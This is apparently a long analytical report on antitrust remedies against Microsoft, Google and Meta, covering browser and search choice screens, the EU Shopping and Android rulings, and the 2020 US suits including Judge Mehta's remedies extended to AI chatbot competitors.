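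From March 2010, Windows users saw the browser menu if Internet Explorer was their default. By November they had downloaded 84 million browsers through it, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2013). This was a better response than XP N received, and much of the difference was due to the menu's design. It reached people who already had Windows and prompted them to choose, so it did not depend on manufacturers choosing to stock an inferior product.

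We cannot tell from the number of downloads how many people switched for good, or how many would have found another browser anyway. Mozilla's Firefox and Google's Chrome were already gaining users quickly, including in America, where Microsoft showed no choice screen. The choice screen probably sped up a change that had already begun.

Microsoft then broke its commitment by leaving the menu out of a Windows 7 update in May 2011, and it did not restore the menu for fourteen months. About 15 million users were not shown it. The Commission fined Microsoft €561 million in March 2013, the first time it had fined a company for breaking commitments of this kind. Jones Day (2013), a law firm, calculates that the fine was 1.02% of a year's turnover, about a tenth of the legal maximum, and that it brought Microsoft's payments to the Commission over a decade to more than €2.2 billion.

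### Did the American case make room for Google?

The best-known argument for the case against Microsoft is that it protected younger internet companies such as Google. In the early 2000s most people reached Google through Internet Explorer. Microsoft could have sent anyone who typed "Google" to its own MSN Search, or shown them a warning about Google's privacy policy. The Boston Globe's *Antitrust law never envisioned massive tech companies like Google* (2018) describes this possibility and cites a report of "informal conjectures" about it inside Microsoft. Gary Reback, a lawyer who had spent years urging the government to sue, told the paper that Microsoft "could have killed Google in the cradle". *What the Microsoft Antitrust Case Taught Us* (2018), by Senator Richard Blumenthal and Tim Wu, argues that the suit prevented Microsoft from using the browser to dominate the next generation of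 internet businesses.

Some evidence suggests that Microsoft held back. Renata Hesse, who represented the Justice Department in the remedy phase, recalls questioning the company's engineers at its headquarters about their work. She says Microsoft was "being watched all the time" and that this slowed it down. Brannon agrees that the scrutiny mattered, probably more than the terms of the decree, which she considers weak. The scrutiny also had an effect in 2007, when Google complained that Windows Vista favoured Microsoft's tool for searching files on a PC and Microsoft agreed to let users choose another default.

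However, Google was already a very large company by 2007. For the years when it was vulnerable, the evidence is much thinner than for IBM's unbundling of its software, because it consists of "informal conjectures" rather than evidence of a plan that lawyers stopped. Microsoft also had other reasons not to block Google, since users would have noticed at once and many would have been angry.

The rival explanation is that technology moved on without help from the courts. Evans (2020), in *How to lose a monopoly*, points to how PCs overtook the mainframes on which IBM had built its dominance. On this view, the next big company succeeds by making a different product, which leaves the old monopoly intact but less important. Stapp (2020), in *Ghosts of Antitrust Past*, applies this to Google and notes that Microsoft closed its own search-advertising product in 2000, which suggests it did not see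 how valuable the business would become. William Page doubts that any company could have held back innovation on the internet, because web pages worked in every browser and on every operating system.

Microsoft did use Internet Explorer to promote its own search service, MSN, by sending it searches typed into the address bar by default, but Google still overtook MSN. This counts against the idea that Google survived only because Microsoft left it alone. But users could ignore this default by visiting another site, so it was much milder than a block or a warning, and the argument for the lawsuit is about those harsher measures.

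The strength of each explanation also depends on the product. The technological explanation is clearly stronger for phones, because Apple and Google built new operating systems for devices that did not need Windows. Legal restraint could have mattered for search engines, which in 2001 still depended on a browser that Microsoft controlled. Gavil seems about right that the prosecution probably gave new companies more room, but that the opening existed because Microsoft had already fallen behind on the internet.

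### The orders and the lawsuit had different effects

The Department of Justice's *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12* (2011) credits the judgment with increasing competition in browsers and media players and helping create the conditions for cloud computing and mobile devices. The browser claim is partly reasonable. Manufacturers could install rival software without fear of punishment, and in 2006 Dell agreed to put Google's search tools on its new PCs. But people could download Firefox without a manufacturer's permission, and Windows still ran on about nine in ten PCs when the judgment expired. The mobile claim is weak because the judgment regulated Microsoft's conduct on PCs and had little bearing on the phones Apple and Google designed.

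The litigation itself put Microsoft under pressure from the beginning. It exposed internal emails, threatened the company with a break-up for more than a year and led to private claims that cost it billions of dollars. Bill Gates said in 2019 that the case had distracted him and that Microsoft would otherwise have won the market for phone software. He has an obvious reason to prefer that explanation for a commercial failure. If he is right, the suit helped Apple and Google partly by making a competitor less effective rather than by stopping exclusion, and it may have left phone buyers without a third serious option.

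Some of the scrutiny came from the remedies, since the technical committee and the regular reports to the court existed only because of the judgment. Even weak obligations can give officials a reason to keep asking questions. But this supervision began after the settlement, when Google was already growing fast. In Google's first years, only the pending suit and the threat of a break-up could have protected it. The government had not brought the suit with Google in mind, since Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded the company in September 1998, four months after the complaint.

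## The European cases on Google Shopping and Android

The European Commission's two best-known cases against Google concern internet search. The first began in 2010 and dealt with Google Shopping, which compares products and prices from many online shops. The second began in 2015 and dealt with the contracts that Android phone makers had to sign to get Google's apps. The Commission won both, and the fines total more than €6.5 billion. The EU's highest court gave its final rulings in 2024 and 2026. Google had to change its conduct long before those rulings, but it designed most of the changes itself, and its rivals gained little from them.

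### Nearly seven years to a decision on Google Shopping

Price-comparison services earn money when visitors click through to a shop, and much of their traffic comes from Google. Google launched its own service in Europe in 2004 as Froogle, which did badly at first. An internal document from 2006 contains the remark "Froogle simply doesn't work". According to the European Commission, Google changed its strategy in 2008. It put its own product results at or near the top of the search page, and its ranking software demoted rival services so far that even the best-placed one appeared on page four on average. The first result on page two gets only about 1% of clicks. Traffic to some rivals dropped suddenly by 85% in Britain and by up to 92% in Germany, while traffic to Google's service grew 45-fold and 35-fold respectively.

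Foundem, a British comparison site, complained, and the Commission opened a formal investigation on 30 November 2010. The Commission first tried to settle with Google. *Remedies for Self-Preferencing* (Hyman, Rahmati and Franklyn, 2026) describes three offers from the company. In April 2013, Google offered to label its own specialised results and show links to three rivals nearby. Critics objected, and the Commission asked for more. Google made a second offer in October 2013 and a third in February 2014, which would have shown three rivals in a format comparable to Google's own but required them to bid for the places. The Commission accepted the third offer, then sought further concessions in September 2014, and the deal collapsed.

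The settlement rounds had taken about a year and a half. A new competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, took over in November 2014 and sent Google formal objections in April 2015. On 27 June 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion and gave it 90 days to treat rival comparison services equally. The US Federal Trade Commission had investigated the same kind of conduct from 2011 to 2013 and closed its inquiry without acting on it.

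### An auction of Google's own design

The Commission ordered Google to position and display rivals' services using the same methods it used for its own, but left Google to work out how. Shearman & Sterling, a law firm, found this surprising because the Commission and Google had spent years discussing draft remedies.

Google chose to auction places in the box of product pictures at the top of the page. Hausfeld's *Antitrust remedies in digital markets*, a law firm's critical analysis, describes how Google first turned its comparison website into a separate unit, Google Shopping Europe, which now bids against outside comparison services for places in the box. Each service uploads offers from the shops it represents and bids on their behalf. Google's software picks the offers that match the user's search, and the winners appear as product ads, each with a small link to the service that placed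 it. Clicking the ad takes the user to the shop, and only the small link leads to the comparison service.

Google earns money from every ad click. When Google Shopping Europe pays for one, the money stays within the corporate group, whereas a rival's payment is a real cost. Foundem rejected the plan before it started, telling Fortune (2017) that an auction would only create another barrier unless Google broke up its general and specialised search businesses. Another person, whom the magazine did not name, called the plan "worse than the commitments" Google offered earlier. That complaint was reasonable in one respect, because the links in the 2014 offer would have taken users to rivals' own services.

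### Clicks for shops, few visitors for rivals

Google considers the auction a success, and a spokesperson told Euronews (2024) that it had generated billions of clicks for more than 800 comparison services. Rivals did become more visible. Hyman and colleagues searched for popular brands in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, and found that rivals placed at least one ad in 87% of the European product boxes and in none of the American ones.

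Most of the clicks, however, went to shops. Hoppner (2020), in *Google's (Non-) Compliance with the EU Shopping Decision*, used data from 17 comparison services from January 2016 to April 2020. Their traffic from Google's ordinary search results stayed flat after the auction began, although European online sales grew by 29% between 2017 and 2019. Google had disclosed that only 1% of users clicked the small links to comparison services. More than half of those links led to Google's own service, so Hoppner puts the rivals' share at less than 0.5% of clicks in the box.

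The services that supplied the data wanted the Commission to take further action, and their flat traffic doesn't show how much they would have had without the auction. But Vestager had reached a similar view by 2019. "We still do not see much traffic for viable competitors," she said, according to TechSpot's *European antitrust chief*.

Google's figure of 800 services also needs explaining. Hoppner cites a 2019 study by the analytics firm Searchmetrics, which found that marketing agencies had placed 71% of the ads that did not come from Google. An agency with clients to advertise could set up a basic comparison site to qualify for the auction and then bid on their behalf. MediaPost reports that the 20 largest participants in Britain had negligible search traffic of their own. Google's count of clicks and the rivals' complaint can therefore both be accurate. The Commission brought the case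 because comparison services were losing visitors, so visits to those services are the better measure of whether the remedy worked.

Low traffic to rivals does not prove that Google disobeyed the order. Truth on the Market's *Case closed* (2021) points out that EU law permits only remedies that are proportionate to the infringement and necessary to end it. An order to stop discriminating gives rivals a fair chance of being seen but does not guarantee them a particular number of visitors. The legal point is sound, but it means a company can comply while the market stays much as it was, as happened when Microsoft offered Windows without its media player.

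A different design might have helped more. In an online simulation by Hyman and colleagues, 23% of users clicked on a picture box labelled Google Shopping, and 21% clicked on a similar box with the invented name Netcompare. Without the pictures, Google's link got 3.5% of clicks and its rivals' links 3.9%. When the researchers split the picture box between Google and a rival, Kelkoo, the service on the left did better:

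| Position of Google's half | Clicks on Google | Clicks on Kelkoo |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 12.8% | 10.1% |
| Right | 8.6% | 15.7% |

Position and pictures affected users' clicks far more than the name did. FairSearch, a group of Google's competitors, paid for part of this research, and the simulation recorded only first clicks. Even so, the research shows that the Commission could have tested Google's plan on users beforehand. Hyman and colleagues know of no competition authority that runs such tests.

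In November 2018 a group of comparison services asked the Commission to start non-compliance proceedings, as Fortune (2018) reported. The Commission could have imposed daily payments of up to 5% of the average daily turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, but it never did. Google later tested a tab that listed comparison sites, but few users clicked on it.

### The Android contracts

The Commission opened its Android investigation in April 2015, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026) describes three kinds of contract that the Commission objected to. To license the Play Store, Google's app shop, a phone maker had to install Google Search and the Chrome browser. It also had to promise not to sell devices running versions of Android that Google had not approved. Google shared advertising revenue with manufacturers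 and phone networks only if they did not install a competing search service on an agreed range of devices.

On 18 July 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion. The General Court, which hears such cases first, upheld most of the decision in September 2022 but struck out the part about revenue sharing and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. On 2 July 2026 the Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal and confirmed that amount.

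The ruling should make some later cases easier to prove. The judges accepted that people tend to stay with the apps already on their phones, and that Google had not shown that quality or preference alone explained this. They also held that the Commission does not always have to work out what would have happened without the contracts, or prove that the contracts could have shut out an equally efficient rival.

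| | Google Shopping | Google Android |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation opened | 30 November 2010 | April 2015 |
| Commission decision | 27 June 2017 | 18 July 2018 |
| General Court ruling | 10 November 2021 | 14 September 2022 |
| Final ruling | 10 September 2024 | 2 July 2026 |
| Opening to decision | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |
| Decision to final ruling | 7.2 years | 8.0 years |
| Opening to final ruling | 13.8 years | 11.2 years |

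Google had to comply with the Commission's orders during its appeals, which took longer than the investigations. It had to treat comparison services equally from late September 2017, seven years before the final ruling. The Android decision gave Google 90 days to end the practices. In October 2018 Google began to let manufacturers in Europe license the Play Store for a fee without Search and Chrome, and sell phones with other versions of Android. A company that appeals can usually give a bank guarantee instead of paying the fine at once, so an order may affect its business well before the fine does.

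The appeals mainly prolonged the legal uncertainty. Rivals suffered more from the years of delay before each decision and the time Google then took to arrive at a workable remedy.

### From a paid to a free choice screen

Google introduced a choice screen in the Android case after discussions with officials, though the Commission did not order one. The screen went through three versions. The first, launched in April 2019, appeared when people opened the Play Store after an update. It offered a list of five search apps and another of five browsers, and users could download as many as they liked.

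*Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2023) describes how search engines bid to be offered as the default on new Android devices. From March 2020, anyone setting up a new Android phone or tablet in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) or Britain had to choose among four search engines. The chosen engine ran the home-screen search box and became the default in Chrome. Google always had one of the four places, and other search engines competed for the remaining three in a quarterly auction for each country. They bid the amount they would pay Google each time a user selected them. The three highest bidders won, and each paid the fourth-highest bid every time a user selected it.

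This auction favoured search engines that earned more per user over those that more people wanted. Suppose one engine makes €10 from each person who selects it and another makes €4. The first can always outbid the second, even if five times as many people would choose the second, because engines pay only when someone selects them. An engine that limits advertising or data collection to protect privacy would tend to lose. In October 2020 DuckDuckGo, Ecosia, Qwant and two other search engines complained publicly to Google and the Commission.

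Google dropped the charge on 1 September 2021, more than three years after the decision. The new menu listed up to twelve search engines, with the five most popular in each country at the top in random order. The menu still appeared only when someone set up a new device.

### How far choice screens moved the market

In the final version of their study, published in 2025, Decarolis and colleagues estimate that the European remedy reduced Google's market share by less than one percentage point, while interventions in Russia and Turkey reduced it by more than ten points. They used the dates of the three interventions to compare search shares in these places with shares in countries where nothing had changed.

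The European remedy would still have been weak if it had covered more devices. In the 2023 version of their paper, which gave a somewhat higher estimate for Europe, Decarolis and colleagues calculated that a choice screen on every Android device would have reduced Google's share by about three percentage points. They got a similar figure for a menu that always included the strongest rival in each country.

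Russia also used a choice screen, but it listed only Google and two Russian search engines, Yandex and Mail.ru. It appeared on phones already in use as well as new ones. The Russian authority had also made Google end its exclusive contracts, and Yandex was a strong competitor that many Russians already knew.

Turkey's competition authority ordered Google to let phone makers choose the default search engine, rather than requiring a choice screen. Google proposed new contracts in August 2019, but they did not satisfy the authority, which imposed a daily fine that November. About two months later, on 9 January 2020, Google submitted acceptable contracts. Huawei, a popular brand in Turkey, then made Yandex the default on its phones.

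Vasquez Duque (2025), in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, objects to citing Russia and Turkey as proof that choice screens work. The objection seems right, because the Turkish result is evidence for changing the default itself, and in both countries Google faced a challenger with the money and local reputation to replace it.

Vasquez Duque's own estimates for choice screens are all small. He compares Europe with four English-speaking countries and finds that Microsoft's 2010 browser menu lowered Internet Explorer's share by about two percentage points at most, which supports the view that the menu had little to do with the browser's decline. He estimates that the choice screens the Digital Markets Act introduced in 2024 lowered Google Search's share by less than one point and Chrome's by less than 2.5 points. His explanation is that current market shares mostly reflect what people want.

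### Experiments with search defaults

A field experiment suggests that people's preferences are less settled than that. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues recruited 2,354 American desktop users and recorded their searches with a browser extension. They asked one group to choose a default search engine and guided them through the change. Only 1.1% of the Google users in this group switched to Microsoft's Bing, which fits the European results.

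Another group could earn $10 by using Bing for two weeks. Of the Google users in this group, 58% took the offer, and a third of those who switched chose to keep Bing afterwards. Many of them said it was better than they had expected. A choice screen cannot correct people's mistaken beliefs about a search engine they have never tried.

The researchers paid a third group $10 to change their default to Bing for two days, after which they could change it back. Among those who had made the switch, Bing's share of use was still 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. When asked why they had stayed with Bing, 35% said they preferred it, while 44% said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered. Defaults are powerful partly because people learn to like what they use and partly because they stop paying attention.

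Allcott and colleagues used these results to simulate several policies. A choice screen in Chrome would raise Bing's market share by 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default in every browser would raise it by about 40 points, but would leave the average user worse off by the equivalent of $71 a year, because many people would keep using a search engine they liked less. If browsers started with Bing and showed a choice screen only after some time, Google's share would fall by nearly 17 points and users would be about as well off as before.

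These are predictions from a model of American desktop users, and people may find it harder to switch on phones. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and one had consulted for Google. The basic finding is still useful for AI assistants, because people also judge them mainly by using them. A menu listing several assistants would probably do little to help an assistant that most users had never tried.

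### Why the cases became an argument for ex-ante rules

Hyman and colleagues write that the EU adopted the Digital Markets Act because individual cases against dominant platforms seemed too slow, expensive and ineffective. Google Shopping was the obvious example. Google began favouring its own service in January 2008, nine and a half years before the Commission ordered it to stop. Under the new law, the Commission named Google a gatekeeper in September 2023, and the Act's duties for gatekeepers applied to it six months later.

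The Shopping decision was also narrow. It covered price comparison in 13 countries, and the Commission said it would have to analyse each of Google's other specialised search services separately. *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024) confirms that a dominant company does not generally break the law by favouring its own products. The Commission won because of the particular features of this market and Google's conduct, and a case about flights or hotels would have needed its own evidence. By contrast, the Digital Markets Act forbids gatekeepers outright from ranking their own services more favourably than other companies'.

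Both cases also showed the weakness of letting the defendant design the remedy. Google knew its systems better than any official did, and it had an incentive to choose the remedy that least harmed its business. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission can specify in advance how a gatekeeper must meet certain duties, including those on Android and search data.

The argument is stronger on speed and scope than on results. Google had insisted for years that it was complying with the 2017 order, yet when the new duties took effect, it added a section for comparison sites to its European search pages and removed its own flight results. Hyman and colleagues conclude that Google believed the new law required more than the 2017 order did. But the choice screens under the same law barely changed Google's share of search. Earlier duties are more likely to help where rivals still have their users,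 as the comparison services did in 2008.

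## The American suits of 2020 against Google and Meta

In October 2020 the Justice Department sued Google, accusing it of paying browser and phone makers to keep rival search engines out. In December the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta, then called Facebook, accusing it of buying Instagram and WhatsApp because they threatened its business. Both markets changed before the cases ended. AI chatbots appeared halfway through the Google case. The judge widened his order to protect them, but he also treated them as a reason for restraint. By the time the Meta case came to trial, TikTok had grown so popular that the FTC could not prove a monopoly.

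| | Google search | Google advertising technology | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suit | October 2020 | January 2023 | December 2020 |
| Ruling on liability | August 2024, against Google | April 2025, against Google | November 2025, for Meta |
| Remedy | Opinion September 2025, final judgment 5 December 2025 | Order September 2026 | None |
| Appeal | Both sides, early 2026 | Google | FTC, January 2026 |

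### How the default contracts protected Google

Judge Amit Mehta heard the search case in Washington in a ten-week trial in autumn 2023 and ruled against Google in August 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) presents the government's side but quotes his findings at length. Google was paying more than $26 billion a year to be the default search engine in browsers and on phones. It paid Apple alone $20 billion in 2022.

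Mehta found that these payments sustained a feedback loop. Most people stay with the default, so the contracts brought Google queries. Google used data on what people searched for and which results they clicked to improve its results, which attracted more users and advertising. It then spent part of the advertising money on the next round of contracts. The contracts covered half of all American searches, and rivals could not collect enough data from the rest to catch up. Neeva, a start-up that built its own index of the web, could answer 60% of its users' queries itself, but it closed within four years of launching its search engine, partly because it had no good way to reach people. Apple could also have built a search engine, but Mehta found that Google's payments discouraged it from doing so.

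### Chatbots arrive between the trial and the remedy

The two sides finished gathering evidence for the trial in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Generative AI therefore played almost no part in the ruling against Google, but it dominated the three-week hearing on remedies in April and May 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that executives from OpenAI and the AI search company Perplexity appeared there alongside those from Google and Apple. Mehta wrote afterwards that generative AI had "changed the course of this case".

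Mehta widened his order to cover AI products and companies. A chatbot that looks things up in a search index does much the same job as a search engine, and an Apple executive testified that AI firms might threaten Google more in the coming years than its existing rivals did. Mehta feared that Google would hold these firms back with the same kinds of contracts it had used before. He therefore applied the limits on contracts to Google's own AI products and let AI companies apply for the help he was ordering for search engines.

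It also made Mehta more cautious. As Reason's *Trump and Biden Tried To Break Up Google. Now They've Both Failed* (2025) recounts, the government had asked for much more in November 2024. It wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, possibly sell Android later, stop paying Apple and Android partners, share data with competitors and not invest in AI products that answer queries. The government dropped the investment ban in March 2025. Mehta rejected the sale of Chrome, compulsory choice screens and a complete ban on payments, according to a later opinion published by the U.S. Department of Justice.

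The arrival of AI most directly affected Mehta's decision about the payments. He thought it more acceptable in 2025 than in 2024 to let Google keep paying for default placement, because AI companies were better funded than any of the older search engines and could compete for placement themselves. He admitted that Google could still pay more than anyone else, but said he hoped it would not simply outbid the AI companies. He said he was prepared to reconsider a ban on the payments if competition did not recover.

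Mehta's refusal to order a sale of Chrome had a separate legal basis. Under a rule from the Microsoft litigation, a harsher remedy requires stronger evidence that the illegal conduct caused the monopoly. Mehta found that the contracts had contributed significantly to Google's position but were not the only reason for it. He concluded that this justified data sharing but not a forced sale. Berin and colleagues observe that the new competition from AI was a further reason for leniency. Even without it, a sale would have been difficult to justify under this rule.

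Mehta's two arguments about AI are compatible, because a company can have billions of dollars and still lack the search data that Google collected over twenty years. But he was counting on the newcomers to win enough distribution while Google kept its main means of buying it.

### What Google has to do

The final judgment runs for six years, and most of it took effect on 3 February 2026. Google may still pay to be the default, but its default contracts can last only a year and must let partners choose a different search engine for particular versions of an operating system or for private browsing. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, adds that Google may no longer tie its services together in these contracts. The ban on exclusive distribution covers Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app, according to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause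 Google Antitrust Order*. A phone maker that installs Gemini can therefore install ChatGPT as well, and can reconsider the arrangement every year.

Google must also give competitors two kinds of data. The first is a single snapshot of parts of its search index, the database of web pages from which it draws results. Mehta meant this as a "kick start" for companies building their own index, and it will go out of date as the web changes. The second is information about users' behaviour, which Google must supply repeatedly. It includes clicks on results, the time a cursor rests on a link and fast returns to the search page (PPC Land, 2026). Google does not have to hand over data that mainly reflect its own engineering, and competitors must pay for what they receive.

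Syndication is meant to help competitors sooner. For five years, Google must supply them with search results and text advertisements to show their own users, on terms no worse than those in its existing contracts. A competitor can use Google's results for at most 40% of its queries in the first year, and for a smaller share after that. From the start, a new search engine must therefore answer at least 60% of its queries using its own index or another supplier. Neeva reached about that level only after building an index and a ranking system, so syndication suits companies that already have some search technology better than beginners.

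Only a "qualified competitor" can get the data or the syndicated results. A company qualifies if it meets security and privacy standards and shows that it plans to invest and compete in, or against, search or search advertising. The second condition lets in AI companies, and OpenAI fits it well. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the 2025 hearing that Google had turned down OpenAI's request for access to its search results. With a licence, OpenAI could use those results to answer questions about current events or local shops while it improved its own index.

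The judgment would benefit competitors only in search. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*, competitors may not train large language models on the syndicated content. The judgment also does not provide chips, computing capacity or access to Google's models. It could help a strong AI developer weaken Google's dominance in search, but it would do little for a company that cannot afford to train a frontier model.

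### A slow start for the data

A technical committee has to work out many of the details, as in the Microsoft case. It advises on how often Google must supply user data, how quickly the syndication limit should fall, what the licences should contain and which companies should qualify. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026) argues that enforcing these duties will take technical expertise and close monitoring. The court appointed the three standing members on 21 January 2026, according to a status report from the U.S. Department of Justice (2026).

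The limits on contracts are in force. Google told the court that, while its appeal was pending, it would comply with everything except the duties to share its data and to syndicate results and ads, PYMNTS reports. It asked Mehta to pause those two duties, and he refused on 7 May 2026. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) quotes him as saying that nobody yet had a "concrete point of reference" for the harm the duties might cause, because they were still months away. Google can ask again once a competitor is about to get access, according to Perlman's *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties* (2026).

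No court has paused data sharing or syndication, but neither could begin until the committee was further along in its work, which went slowly. In May the parties were disputing how much Google could see of the information that other companies gave the committee, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026). A company may hesitate to apply if doing so could reveal its plans to Google. Mehta thought Google deserved more information about the committee itself, May reported in June in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee* (2026). In August the two sides were still reviewing a proposal to protect the committee's staff against legal claims. Google then complained that the enforcers were asking for measures beyond the judge's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

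Part of this delay was hard to avoid, because search histories can reveal illnesses, debts and political views, and a careless release would harm people who have nothing to do with the case. But Mehta expected the data to take years to affect competition even after companies received them. SiliconANGLE's *EU orders Google to share search data with rivals* (2026) reports that the EU imposed its own version of the duty in a separate order in July 2026.

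*Google Wants To Hit Pause on Search Remedies*, by the American campaign group Public Knowledge, warns that during a long delay to the remedies Google could secure distribution for AI as firmly as it once did for search. Searches through Apple's Safari browser fell in 2025 for the first time in 22 years, which suggests that people were moving to AI, and Google already has a financial relationship with Apple that no rival AI company can match. The one-year limit reduces this danger because Apple can reconsider each year, but Google can still make the highest offer every time.

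### Google's appeal

The appeal is before the federal appeals court in Washington, which also decided the Microsoft case in 2001. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked the court to hear oral argument as soon as 9 December 2026. The court had not set a date by 21 October, when the government filed its final brief. A Google win on liability would overturn the whole judgment. After the appeals court rules, either side could ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

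Google's main argument, which PPC Land describes, is that Mehta used the wrong legal test. He asked whether the contracts reasonably appeared capable of helping to maintain the monopoly. Google says a court should first decide whether a company did anything other than compete well, and only then ask about the effect. Otherwise, it argues, a judge could condemn a monopolist for offering the best product at the best price.

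Google says it became the default by offering the best search engine. Apple judged it the best, and Judge Mehta found that Microsoft could never have offered Apple enough to make Bing a more profitable default than Google. The browser maker Mozilla switched its default from Google to Yahoo in 2014, then returned to Google after many users left Yahoo's search engine and Yahoo added more advertisements. Google also points out that Apple and Mozilla were free to promote other search engines, and that users could change the default in a few steps.

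The government replies that Apple and Mozilla made their choice while Google's contracts were stopping rivals from improving. Its best evidence comes from Windows PCs, where Microsoft's Edge browser uses Bing by default. Mehta found that the extra queries had helped Bing become nearly as good as Google on the desktop. Google answers that it still has 80% of searches on Windows devices, largely because people download Chrome. Since Bing failed to win most Windows users even at nearly equal quality, a remedy that gives Google's rivals better data may help them less than the government hopes.

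The share of searches that the contracts cover could also decide the appeal. By Google's count, just over half of American queries reach search engines through channels that no one has challenged. Another 28% come through Safari and Firefox, and 19% through Android devices. Google's appeal concentrates on the browser contracts. If the judges decide those were lawful, the case would rest on the Android contracts alone. The government thinks 19% is enough, because under the Microsoft ruling a monopolist's exclusive contracts can be illegal even when they cover less than the 40 or 50% of a market usually required.

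Google also argues that Mehta defined the market too narrowly. People often look for a blender on Amazon or a hotel on Expedia, and Google says it lacks monopoly power once such sites count as competitors. The government answers that no specialised site can handle every kind of question, and that people who use these sites more also use Google more. The government's account of how people search seems better, although Google has a point about the commercial queries that earn its revenue.

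Google objects to the remedy partly on causation, arguing that Mehta never measured how much of its position came from the contracts and how much from a better product. The government says that nobody can reconstruct how search would have developed over more than a decade without the contracts, and that the company that broke the law should bear that uncertainty. If the appeals court required such a measurement, judges dealing with fast-changing industries could rarely order more than an end to the illegal conduct.

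Google also argues that there is no legal basis for helping generative AI companies, because their products did not exist when it signed the contracts and Mehta himself called their market highly competitive. This argument is weaker against the contract limits than against data sharing, because Google proposed extending those limits to AI. The closest precedent for data sharing is the Microsoft order on communications protocols, which the appeals court upheld in 2004 even though withholding the protocols had played no part in Microsoft's violation. That precedent supports Mehta's power to account for a new technology in his order.

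### The government's appeal over payments

The U.S. Department of Justice no longer seeks to force Google to sell Chrome. It now wants to ban Google from paying browser and phone companies for search traffic, even under non-exclusive contracts. State enforcers want the same ban, and Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes their warning that Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

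Mehta refused to ban the payments because a ban might hurt the companies that receive them. Without the money, browsers could get worse or phones more expensive, at least for a while. He also cited a study predicting that a ban would cut Google's market share considerably but leave consumers worse off in the short run, since most of them prefer Google. He could not be sure these harms would happen, but he thought the risk was reason enough.

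The government says Judge Mehta weighed hardship to others before establishing that his remedy would restore competition. In a 1961 case about the chemical company du Pont, the Supreme Court held that a judge must first make sure a remedy will restore competition, and may consider hardship to others only when choosing between remedies that would all work. Mehta never decided whether his order would work without a ban on payments, and he acknowledged that continued payments could weaken its effect. He had also found that Google's payments discouraged Apple from entering search, but his order does nothing about that.

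This is a strong legal argument, but the practical effect of a ban is harder to predict. If Apple and its customers do prefer Google, Apple might keep it as the default without payment, and Google would save some $20 billion a year. A ban would still give Apple a reason to build its own search engine or make a deal with an AI company that could pay. The government argues that a ban would work faster than data sharing, because browser and phone makers would immediately have to look elsewhere for revenue. But it is only asking the appeals court to send the question back to Mehta, so winning the appeal would lead to more argument about the remedy.

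### The advertising-technology case

The federal government and a group of states brought a separate suit in January 2023 over the software that places advertisements on websites. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled against Google in April 2025, and the government asked for a break-up here too. On 2 September 2026 she refused to order the sale of Google's advertising exchange, the publication of the code that decides its auctions, or a possible later sale of the rest of its software for publishers, according to PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026). *Google's ad tech monopoly will remain, but must relax rules* (Hale, 2026) reports that Google must instead relax its rules and accept a monitor. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts this as the American agencies' third failure in three attempts to break up a large technology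 company. The Justice Department has not ruled out an appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

### Meta and the arrival of TikTok

Facebook bought Instagram for $1 billion in 2012 and WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014. The FTC reviewed both deals at the time and allowed them, but in December 2020 it sued and asked the court to undo them. Its evidence of motive included a 2008 email in which Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, wrote that "it is better to buy than compete".

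The case was slow to start. Judge James Boasberg dismissed the first complaint in June 2021 because the FTC had not backed up its claim about Facebook's market share, and he let a revised version proceed in January 2022. He also dismissed a parallel suit by most American states, ruling that they had waited too long, and the appeals court agreed in 2023. The FTC's trial opened in April 2025, more than a decade after Facebook bought WhatsApp.

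The FTC said Meta had a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning apps people use to keep up with friends and family. It counted only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and MeWe, a small network. It left out TikTok and YouTube because people mostly go there to watch videos by strangers. This market definition was a reasonable description of social media when Facebook made its purchases, and TikTok did not reach America under that name until 2018.

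Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025. The FTC had sued under a law that lets it go to court when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the rules. He took this to mean that the FTC had to prove that Meta had a current monopoly, whatever power it had held in the past, so he looked at how people were using the apps in 2025. Americans were spending only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at posts from friends. Much of the rest went on videos that software had picked for them, as on TikTok.

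Boasberg also looked at what people did when one of the apps was unavailable. When India banned TikTok in 2020, and when the app was briefly unavailable in America in January 2025, many users turned to Facebook and Instagram. When Meta's services failed in 2021, people moved from Meta's apps to TikTok. In an experiment for the trial, researchers paid people to use Meta's apps less, and those people spent much of the time they saved on TikTok and YouTube. Boasberg concluded that TikTok belonged in the market and that including it was enough on its own to defeat the FTC's case.

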